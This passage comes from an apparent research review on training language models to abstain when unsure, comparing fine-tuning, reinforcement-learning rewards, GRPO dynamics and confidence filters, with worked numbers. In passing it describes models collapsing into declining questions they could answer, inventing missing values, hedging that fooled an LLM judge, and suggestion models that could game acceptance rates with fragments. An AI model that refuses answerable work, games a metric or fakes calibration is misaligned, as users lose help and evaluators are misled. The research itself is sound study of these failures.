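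CRaFT scored higher than training on correctness alone on all four tests, but on three of them it didn't make the model decline less often. On MMLU, the model answered 63% of questions with CRaFT, down from 86% with correctness alone. It gave 12.0 fewer wrong answers and 10.6 fewer right ones per 100 questions, so CRaFT is the better choice there if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.9 times the credit for a right one. That trade is reasonable for many uses, but it doesn't fix over-abstention. On Natural Questions, the original model scored 5.0 when told that it could decline, well above its score after either kind of training.

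The experiments may also exaggerate the original problem. Both methods trained the model on four "I don't know" examples for every answered one, which encourages it to decline questions whether or not their labels conflict.

### Training on a single problem

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) does not use the quiz. It studies how reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, handle problems that omit necessary information. In the training problem, the price of a payphone call drops to 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute, but the initial rate is missing. Qwen3 4B, an open reasoning model, often notices such a gap but invents a value and gives a precise answer anyway.

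The same model does better when an instruction tells it to abstain from unanswerable questions. Li and Gu trained the model to behave as if it always had that instruction. At each of ten updates, the model writes 32 solutions to the payphone problem without the instruction. A frozen copy that does have the instruction reads the same solutions and computes its own probabilities for every next token. Training then reduces the difference between the two, which at each position is

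$$\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{p_{\text{instructed}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the reasoning has just noted the missing rate, and the model gives 0.7 to a token that begins an assumption and 0.3 to one that begins an abstention. If the instructed copy gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the difference is 0.58. Where the two agree, as they mostly do on ordinary arithmetic, it is zero and the model learns nothing.

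Li and Gu tested the models on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable problems in maths, history and science. A response counted as correct if it solved an answerable problem or abstained on an unanswerable one.

| Model | Original | With instruction | Trained on 1,120 problems | Trained on the payphone problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.7% | 75.5% | 75.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.9% | 81.9% | 82.8% | 86.6% |
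| Qwen3 8B | 68.0% | 83.9% | 84.7% | 87.4% |

For the 4B model, success on unanswerable problems rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while success on answerable ones fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. It wrongly abstained on 3.2% of answerable problems, up from none.

Comparing the single example with the set of 1,120 problems exaggerates its value, because about two-fifths of that set was solvable and so taught the model little. When Li and Gu trained the 4B model on 672 unanswerable problems instead, it reached 86.0% with only 1.2% false abstentions. Training on one good example nearly matched this result.

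The choice of example also mattered. Six other unanswerable problems gave results between 66.7% and 83.9%, all below the result for the payphone problem. A version of the payphone problem with the initial rate restored gave 66.1%, about the same as without training, so the missing information was essential. Li and Gu describe the training example as unlabelled. The loss uses no label, but someone had to choose a problem known to be unanswerable.

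They also checked whether the 4B model had become better at detecting missing information. A simple classifier that read the original model's hidden states separated answerable from unanswerable problems with an AUROC of 0.957, and the same classifier scored 0.955 on the trained model. However, among cases where the written reasoning identified a gap, the share with an invented answer fell from 42.7% to 4.5%. Training appears to have made the model's final answers reflect gaps it could already detect.

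Unlike a missing premise, however, a missing fact is not visible in the question. Li and Gu note that their method would not help when neither the hidden states nor the instructed copy detects any uncertainty.

### Self-knowledge or a manner of speaking

A model can learn to sound uncertain without learning when it is likely to be wrong. In one case, *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) describes an attempt to teach small models to check their work and acknowledge uncertainty, using 1,085 examples written by larger models. An internal draft reported that Qwen3 0.6B had gained 33.9 points on a test of appropriate uncertainty and 15.3 points on a coding test.

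Neither gain held up on a second check, and Sadasivan withheld the draft. In the uncertainty test, the language model acting as judge had treated hedging phrases as evidence of good calibration, whether or not they were justified. Under identical scoring, the trained model got 12.07 points out of 25 and the original 12.39. The coding test had cut off responses at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the trained model solved 28% of the problems and the original 36%. The trained model had learned to write phrases such as "let me reconsider", but when told its first answer was wrong, it corrected itself 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% before training.

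Other models wrote the hedging in this data, so it wasn't tied to what the small model knew. Quizzing the model is meant to prevent this mismatch, so the result isn't direct evidence against R-Tuning or Idk-SFT. Size may matter too, since the models had at most 2.3 billion parameters. A classifier reading the hidden states of the largest, Gemma 4 E2B, couldn't predict the model's errors on new questions about French cooking (AUROC 0.516). Before any training, Gemma 4 E2B sounded confident in 91% of its correct answers and the same share of its incorrect ones.

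The evidence for self-knowledge in the larger models is better but incomplete. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which their model could not have read, and collected another 1,000 questions that it could almost certainly answer. The version that states its confidence in words declined 79.9% of the first set and 3.6% of the second. A general tendency to decline would not explain that difference, but the model might be declining questions that look obscure rather than recognizing what it doesn't know.

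R-Tuning's labels could teach the same thing. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the questions that their own models had answered, and its answers usually varied more on the ones their models had got wrong. The labels therefore partly mark questions that are hard for language models in general. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with borrowed labels comes closest to separating the two explanations, but it would need the same share of "I don't know" answers in each dataset to decide between them.

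## Rewarding the choice not to answer

Fine-tuning on quiz results fixes in advance which questions a model should decline. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's own choices, including the choice not to answer.

### Code suggestions

Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Its model runs after every keystroke or cursor movement, over 400 million times a day. The next edit is often impossible to predict, and a wrong suggestion is distracting. In 2025 Cursor trained the model to stay silent in such cases.

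Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain Cursor Tab's reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. To maximize its expected reward, the model should show a suggestion only if acceptance is at least 25% likely. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model can jump to other places in the code. Training requires user responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each update and collects responses before making the next one. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

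The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and nearly all the suggestions that disappeared were unwanted.

GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, left this decision to a separate filter. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues, who describe Thakkar's finding, guess that the score estimated how likely the programmer was to accept the suggestion, but what the filter learned to predict is unknown.

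Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, trained a filter of this kind on records of 535 programmers using Copilot at Microsoft. In past sessions, it could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, 95% of which programmers had rejected. About half of the hidden suggestions could have been ruled out before Copilot generated them. GitHub later adopted a minimal version of the filter.

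Mozannar and colleagues also worked out where the threshold should be if the aim is to save time. A suggestion is worth showing if its chance of acceptance exceeds

$$\frac{\text{time to check it} + \text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code by hand} - \text{time to edit the suggestion}}$$

For example, if checking takes 3 seconds, waiting takes none, writing takes 20 and editing takes 8, the threshold is 3/12, or 25%.

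But they warn against using acceptance itself as the reward. The first few words of a suggestion are more likely to be right than the whole of it, so a model could raise its acceptance rate by offering fragments. To test this, they cut off correct solutions to 164 Python problems at every possible point and used a model of programmer behaviour to pick the version of each most likely to be accepted. When the prompt already included one to three lines of the solution, the behaviour model picked a version that ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems, and a single token for at least 40. It showed no such preference when the prompt contained only the problem description. The bias may come partly from the training data, which came from Copilot suggestions that may have been short. Cursor's adjustment for size could counteract the bias, but Jackson and colleagues do not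 give the formula.

### How a group of replies sets the reward

For chatbots, the closest equivalent to Cursor's reward is in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on factual questions. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

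TruthRL uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the common variant of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same question with their average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so if reply $i$ has reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows two groups of eight replies.

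| Group | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of an answer | Advantage of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstaining | −0.75 | 0.43 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 4 correct, 4 abstaining | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |

Abstaining earns 0 in both groups. In the first group, that is better than the average of −0.75, so training reinforces it. In the second group, the model gets the question right whenever it tries, so the average is 0.5 and training discourages abstaining.

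In a mixed group, abstaining has a positive advantage if there are more wrong answers than correct ones. If the penalty for a wrong answer is $L$ instead of 1, abstaining has a positive advantage when $L$ times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of correct ones. This is the threshold rule $p < L/(1+L)$, with the chance $p$ of being right estimated from the answers in the group.

When training compares groups of sampled responses and rewards only correct answers, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. A group containing only wrong answers and abstentions then gives the model no training signal, while a group that also contains correct answers discourages abstaining, so such training never favours abstention.

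### What TruthRL achieved

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. In the next table, R-Tuning is a version that replaces the answer with "I don't know" for any question the model failed in all 256 attempts.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
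| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, correct answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Both methods that rewarded only correct answers almost eliminated abstention. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with ordinary GRPO on two other sets of questions also hardly ever expressed uncertainty. Per 100 questions, models trained with TruthRL gave 3.7 fewer correct answers than models trained with reinforcement learning for correct answers alone, but also 20 fewer wrong ones, which is a good trade for almost any use.

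The trade-off was less favourable without retrieved documents. Averaged over four sets of questions, Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

TruthRL's abstention also seems to depend on the question more than R-Tuning's does. TruthRL declined 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unlike anything in its training, it declined only 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than the original model. The R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the same problems.

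Wei and colleagues also tried giving a full point for abstaining on questions the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This made the results slightly worse, probably because the labels went out of date as the model learned.

### Choosing the penalty

TruthRL has one fixed penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues' method, *Reinforced Hesitation*, trains a separate model for each penalty $L$. They had first tried stating the penalty in the prompt, but eleven leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically abstained on less than 1% of questions even when told that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points.

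The main experiments used Qwen3 1.7B, trained on logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and the others always lie. With the penalty $L$ set to 0, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1 to 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5 to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60 to 95% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

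The training run with $L = 10$ nearly ended the same way. After 80 steps the model was declining 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it was declining only 10% of them, but still over 95% of the hard ones. A developer who stopped the run at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty was too high.

The next table shows results for Qwen3.5 4B on difficult maths problems. The last two columns give the score per 100 problems with a penalty of 1 or 10 points for each wrong answer.

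| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers but lost one correct answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty to 10 avoided another 3.5 wrong answers but lost about 25 correct ones. Each model in the table did best under the penalty it had trained with, but this held for only three of the five penalties tested.

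A single model that could adjust to a penalty stated in its prompt would be more convenient. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one by varying the penalty across problems and stating it in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for the separate models. A model trained only with the average penalty did slightly better.

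Separate models can also be combined in a *cascade*, where the most cautious model tries each problem first and passes it to the next model if it abstains. On the maths problems, a cascade of five models got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem, compared with 91.1% for the majority answer from 16 attempts by the $L = 0$ model. But the cascade ends with the $L = 0$ model, which hardly ever abstains, so 10% of the cascade's final answers were wrong. Without that last model, the cascade got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the $L = 1$ model on its own.

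### A sweep of abstention rewards

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward $r$ for abstaining. Answering then earns $2p - 1$ on average, so the threshold is $(1+r)/2$. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
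|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The lack of abstention at −0.5 matches the threshold rule, since each question has four possible answers and even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right. As the reward rose, Qwen gradually declined more questions, while Granite went from declining 7% to 78% and then to all of them. The test set had only about 100 questions, so smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

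The same method did not teach Granite to abstain on maths problems with open answers. Before training, the model declined only 0.03% of the problems. Training sampled eight replies to each problem, so roughly one group of replies in 400 would have contained an abstention to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25, Granite got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and declined none.

To get around this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model answered 35% of problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the other 39%. They present this as halving the untrained model's wrong answers. Compared with the model that never abstained, however, it gave 31 fewer correct answers per 100 problems and only 8 fewer wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong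 answer is at least about four times the reward for a correct one.

### Rewarding confidence and explanations

Other rewards make finer distinctions between replies. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) presents FiSCoRe, a method that has the model answer each question ten times and add "sure" or "unsure" to each answer. A second model groups answers with the same meaning. A "sure" answer earns a point if its group contains at least five of the ten answers, and an "unsure" answer earns a point if its group is smaller. For example, if six answers name Paris, three Lyon and one Nice, "Paris, sure" and "Lyon, unsure" each earn the point, but "Lyon, sure" does not.

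This measures consistency rather than correctness, so a model that makes the same mistake in all ten answers still earns the point for saying "sure". A separate reward for correct answers discourages the mistake but doesn't encourage the model to say "unsure".

An and Xu trained on simple facts from ParaRel and counted "unsure" as abstaining. Their combined score, which runs from 0 to 100, is high only if a model keeps answering what the original model got right and also declines what it got wrong. With Llama 3 8B, FiSCoRe scored 74.3 on ParaRel itself, below R-Tuning's 79.0, but did much better on other sets of questions:

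| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with one label per question | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| FiSCoRe | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

On TriviaQA and SciQ, most of the improvement over R-Tuning came with the switch to reinforcement learning. Judging each answer separately made the larger difference only on Natural Questions.

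A reply of "I don't know" is more useful if it tells the user what is missing. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model with three billion parameters on a mixture of answerable problems and problems that nobody could solve as stated. One problem, for example, asks for $x^2 + y$ but never defines $y$. The rewards, leaving out a point for correct formatting, are:

| Reply | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
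|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with what is missing | −1 | 1 |

A second language model judges whether the explanation correctly identifies what is missing. The extra 0.7 points also affect when the first model should decline. Suppose it would have a 50% chance of solving the problem if the problem is answerable. If it can't identify what is missing, it should decline only when it estimates at least an 83% chance that the problem is unanswerable. If it can, the threshold drops to 60%.

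Liang and colleagues report that the trained model was far better than the original at declining and explaining, and that it handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. But the reward does not train a model to admit ignorance. On an answerable problem, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so guessing scores better however little the model knows.

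### When the answer rate stops responding

Zhang and colleagues found that developers often can't set a model's answer rate by changing the reward for abstaining, although the threshold rule suggests they could. They trained models with TruthRL's method, varying this reward. The table shows the coverage of Qwen2.5 7B, trained separately on each set of questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
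|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

Tripling the threshold barely changed how often the model answered, and on PopQA it answered slightly more often. Across three models and three sets of questions, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. In further runs with Qwen2.5 7B, the model answered nearly everything when abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer. Raising the reward for abstaining to −0.9 cut coverage sharply, and further increases made little difference.

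The reward had a larger effect in other experiments, so a narrow range of abstention rates is common but not inevitable. When Wei and colleagues raised the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5, the abstention rate on CRAG rose from 15% to 34%, and Qwen3 4B's rate in the medical sweep rose from 0 to 41%.

### Why a model may stop answering

Che and colleagues, who proved that a model can drift towards declining everything, trace the drift to the way training adjusts the decision to answer. Let $a$ be the probability that the model answers a question and $v = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$ the score behind it. If answering earns $m$ points on average, each training step moves $v$ in proportion to

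$$a(1-a)\,\big[m - \beta(v - v_0)\big]$$

The term $\beta(v - v_0)$ is an *anchor*, a penalty developers commonly add to keep the model from drifting away from its original score $v_0$. The factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies both the reward and the anchor. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Once the model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the anchor does much to make it start again.

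This does harm because the same weights control the decision for every question. If the model learned each decision separately, there would be no harm, since $m$ is positive for questions it can answer well. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering scores an average of 0.45 on the easy questions and −3.4 on the hard ones. The overall average is about −1.5, so the model first learns to answer less often, including on the easy questions.

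Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with trivia questions, requiring the model to begin every reply with either an "answer" token or a "refuse" token. They tracked 500 questions it could already answer well. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from essentially 1 to below 0.01 in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and the median stayed at 1, so the hard questions had caused the collapse. A seven-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and declined almost everything for about 6,000 steps before it began answering again.

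GRPO adds another problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel out the size of the penalty. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and one gives a wrong answer with penalty $L$. The wrong answer is $\frac{7}{8}L$ below the average, and the standard deviation is $\frac{\sqrt{7}}{8}L$, so its advantage is −2.65 whatever the value of $L$. A correct answer in its place would get +2.65. Once answers are this rare, the model trains as if every penalty were 1 and the threshold 50%. This may help explain why changing the reward made so little difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, although their models never stopped answering altogether, so this extreme case doesn't apply to them. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation in their puzzle experiments, where the penalty did make a difference.

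A full collapse requires the model's overall accuracy to be below the threshold, so that answering every question scores worse than abstaining. The medical sweep fits this well. Granite got 47% of the questions right before training, and its abstention rate jumped when the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%. Qwen got 67.5% right, above the highest threshold of 65%, and never collapsed. But accuracy below the threshold doesn't always lead to collapse. On the maths problems in *Reinforced Hesitation*, a penalty of 10 put the threshold at 91%, and even the model trained only to answer got only 88.6% right. The model trained with that penalty still answered about two-thirds of the problems.

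Che and colleagues designed the question mixtures in their experiments to meet the condition, and the models declined with a single token. No one has tested whether the same thing happens as quickly when a model declines in free text.

They propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence $c$, and training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. The reward for confidence is $1 - (y - c)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The system applies a confidence threshold only once the model is in use. With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered after thresholding rose from 47% to about 80%.

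### A reward that adapts

Zeng and colleagues keep abstention in training but change its reward as the model learns. They had found that fixed rewards tended to make a model abstain either almost always or almost never. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. Llama 3.1 8B, which got only 19% of maths problems right before training, learned to express uncertainty on every training problem when doing so earned 0.5 or more. Qwen3 8B, which got 75% right, hardly ever expressed uncertainty at any of the rewards they tried.

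They blame the way GRPO compares each reply's reward with the group average. If a group has one correct reply that earns 1, three wrong ones that earn 0 and four abstentions that earn 0.8 each, the average reward is 0.525. The correct reply is 0.475 above the average and the four abstentions are together 1.1 above it, so training pushes more than twice as hard towards abstaining as towards the correct answer.

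Their method, UCPO, computes the advantages of correct and wrong answers without counting the abstentions. It then gives each abstention the advantage of a correct answer multiplied by

$$\gamma = \frac{P_w}{P_u + P_w}(1 - P_u) - \frac{P_r}{P_r + P_w}P_u$$

where $P_r$, $P_w$ and $P_u$ are the shares of correct, wrong and abstaining replies. The first part rewards abstaining while errors are common, and the second discourages it as abstentions and correct answers become more common. In the example, the correct reply has an advantage of 1.73 and $\gamma$ is 0.09, so the four abstentions together get 0.62, about a third of the push towards the correct answer.

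This prevented both extremes. After training, Llama declined 39% of the maths problems, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 19% to 28%. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of academic questions, its scores work out to about 60% of questions right and 14% wrong, compared with 71% and 29% after ordinary GRPO. When Zeng and colleagues removed the changing multiplier, Llama declined about 80% of the questions.

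UCPO did less well in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On PopQA, Qwen3 8B answered 41% of the questions after UCPO training and got 72% of those wrong. After TruthRL training, it answered 20% and got 31% of those wrong. One possible reason is that UCPO discards any group that doesn't contain both a correct and a wrong answer. For example, it discards a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, which TruthRL would use to train the model strongly towards abstaining. UCPO therefore doesn't directly train the model to decline questions it never answers correctly, and PopQA probably contains many of these because it covers many obscure subjects.

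## Learned abstention compared with a confidence filter

Qwen3 8B had a much higher error rate on PopQA after UCPO training than after TruthRL training, but it also answered twice as many questions. A model that answers more questions usually has to answer harder ones, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues instead compared each trained model with a confidence filter that let through the same number of answers. On PopQA, the original Qwen3 8B with a filter had a lower error rate than either trained model, at 52% when it answered as many questions as the UCPO model and 28% when it answered as many as the TruthRL model.

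That result was unusually bad for TruthRL, which had a lower error rate than the same filter in the other eight combinations of model and question set. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether TruthRL achieved those lower error rates by declining the right questions or by answering better.

### Comparing at the same coverage

Any single score either assigns a value to abstentions or ignores them. The table shows four common scores for Zhang and colleagues' two example models from the first section.

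| Score | Answers 5%, 99% of them right | Answers 80%, 90% of them right | Treatment of abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% | Same as a wrong answer |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% | Same as a right answer |
| Right minus wrong | 4.9 | 64 | Halfway between |
| Right answers, share of answers given | 99% | 90% | Ignored |

Each model does better on two of the four scores. A model can also improve a score without getting better at choosing which answers to withhold. If it gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and withholds half its answers at random, its wrong answers fall to about 20.

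A *risk-coverage curve* avoids this by plotting the risk at every possible coverage. To draw one, rank the drafts by confidence and release them one at a time. The ten drafts from the first section, of which the fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth were wrong, give this curve:

| Coverage | 10–40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 25% | 33% | 40% |

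The average of the ten risks, known as the area under the curve, is 15%. A random ranking would average 40%. A perfect one would still average 11%, because it must eventually include the four wrong drafts. Some papers, such as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), plot accuracy instead of risk, so a larger area is better in their plots.

A model trained to abstain has a single point of risk and coverage rather than a curve. If it answers seven of these ten questions and gets two wrong, its coverage is 70% and its risk is 29%. The filter's risk is 14% at this *matched coverage*, so it does better than the trained model there.

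### Splitting risk into two abilities

At a fixed coverage, a method can reduce errors only by answering better or by withholding more of the wrong answers. Let $N$ be the number of questions, $r_0$ the share that the starting model gets wrong, and $c$ the coverage afterwards. Training may correct some answers and break others, so

$$\text{errors after} = \text{errors before} - (\text{corrected} - \text{broken}) - \text{wrong answers withheld}$$

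Dividing by $cN$, the number of answers given, turns this into the risk:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Zhang and colleagues define the *answering ability*, $G_{\text{ans}}$, as the number of answers that changed from wrong to right minus the number that changed from right to wrong, divided by the number of answers given. The *distinguishing ability*, $G_{\text{dis}}$, is the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong. A confidence filter doesn't change the answers, so its $G_{\text{ans}}$ is zero.

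Here is an invented case in which the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and each method answers 70.

| Method | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Corrected minus broken | Errors left | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 18 | 12 | 0 | 22 | 31.4% |
| Strong filter | 24 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 22.9% |
| Trained model | 24 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 17.1% |

For the trained model, the formula gives 57.1% − 5.7% − 34.3% = 17.1%. The model appears to have learned when to abstain only when it is compared with the weak filter. The strong filter abstains just as well, and the remaining gap of 5.7 points comes entirely from the four extra right answers.

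The factor $(1-c)/c$ is 4 at 20% coverage and 0.25 at 80%, so choosing the right questions to answer matters far more when a system declines most of them. The split may slightly overstate the benefit of training. If the trained model declines a question it has learned to answer, the abstention still counts as good because the starting model would have been wrong.

### Four ways to score a draft

How well a filter works depends on its confidence estimator. Zhang and colleagues tried the three described in the first section: *answer probability*; *P(True)*, the model's judgment of its own answer; and a *correctness probe*, a classifier that reads the hidden state and is trained on the model's own answers, labelled right or wrong. They also tried *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times.

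For semantic entropy, the model answered each question ten more times. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other, so "Paris" and "the city of Paris" would count as one. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy over the meanings of a model's ten answers to the same question is 0 if all ten agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings and 2.30 if they all differ. The system declines to answer when the entropy is high. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times gets an entropy of 0, so the method can't catch consistent errors.

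The probe follows the method in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), which uses the hidden state at the last token of the exact answer. On five question sets, that paper's probe for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96, compared with 0.55 to 0.74 for one score based on token probabilities.

The next table compares TruthRL with three of the filters at TruthRL's own coverage, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions.

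| Method | Declined questions the starting model got wrong | Net corrections per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| P(True) | 74.8% | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 |

TruthRL seems much better at choosing what to decline than a filter based on answer probability. A filter based on semantic entropy chooses just as well as TruthRL, whose remaining advantage is that it answers better. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 7B, for example, semantic entropy and TruthRL were almost equally good at picking out errors (86.8% and 86.2%), but TruthRL's risk was 16.2%, compared with 22.1% for the filter.

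This fits the earlier evidence on SelectiveNet, whose gains may also have come from a better predictor rather than from its selection head.

### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If better answers explain TruthRL's lead, a developer could train the model only to answer well and leave abstention to a filter. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The first stage is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. This stage raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. The second stage fits a confidence estimator to the trained model and sets a confidence threshold for abstaining.

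The table gives average risk at matched coverage, with a correctness probe as the filter. The TruthRL row averages three versions with different rewards for abstaining.

| Trained method | Risk of trained method | Original model with filter | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

R-Tuning and UCPO performed worse than even a confidence filter on the original model. TAPS beat R-Tuning by 8.1 points and UCPO by 9.4, but it beat TruthRL by only 1.5 points and had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons.

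TAPS clearly beat TruthRL on one model and roughly matched it on two. On Qwen3 8B, which reasons before it answers, TAPS won all nine comparisons, by 5.1 points on average. On Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it won eight of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The 27 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same nine pairs of model and question set. The operator of a TAPS system can also change its coverage at any time, so TAPS is the better default for questions like these even where it only matches TruthRL.

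However, accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less reliable, especially in Llama, where answer probability, P(True) and semantic entropy all became worse at ranking answers on some question sets. The probe stayed more reliable because the researchers refitted it after training. The improvement in answers usually outweighed the loss of reliability, and the area under the risk-coverage curve improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and estimator.

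Zhang and colleagues also tried putting a filter on top of TruthRL, using Qwen3 8B. The combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, but TAPS did better as coverage approached TruthRL's own. The filter can only withhold more of TruthRL's answers, because TruthRL gives no draft answer to the questions it declines.

### A separate test on Qwen3 14B

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reached a similar conclusion with a larger model and a different filter. Its researchers trained Qwen3 14B to answer or abstain using four variants of reinforcement learning, each with three random seeds. The training prompts stated confidence thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and the main tests used 65% and 85%, both unseen in training.

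The alternative was to filter answers without changing the answering model. One filter used P(True), adjusted on 500 questions so that its values matched the observed accuracy. The other, a *learned selector*, was a copy of the model trained further on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs to judge whether an answer was right.

The table averages results over the two thresholds. Scores are points per 100 questions under the paper's scoring rule from the first section, in which abstaining earns 0.

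| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Risk | Natural Questions: score | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −14.1 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.9 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
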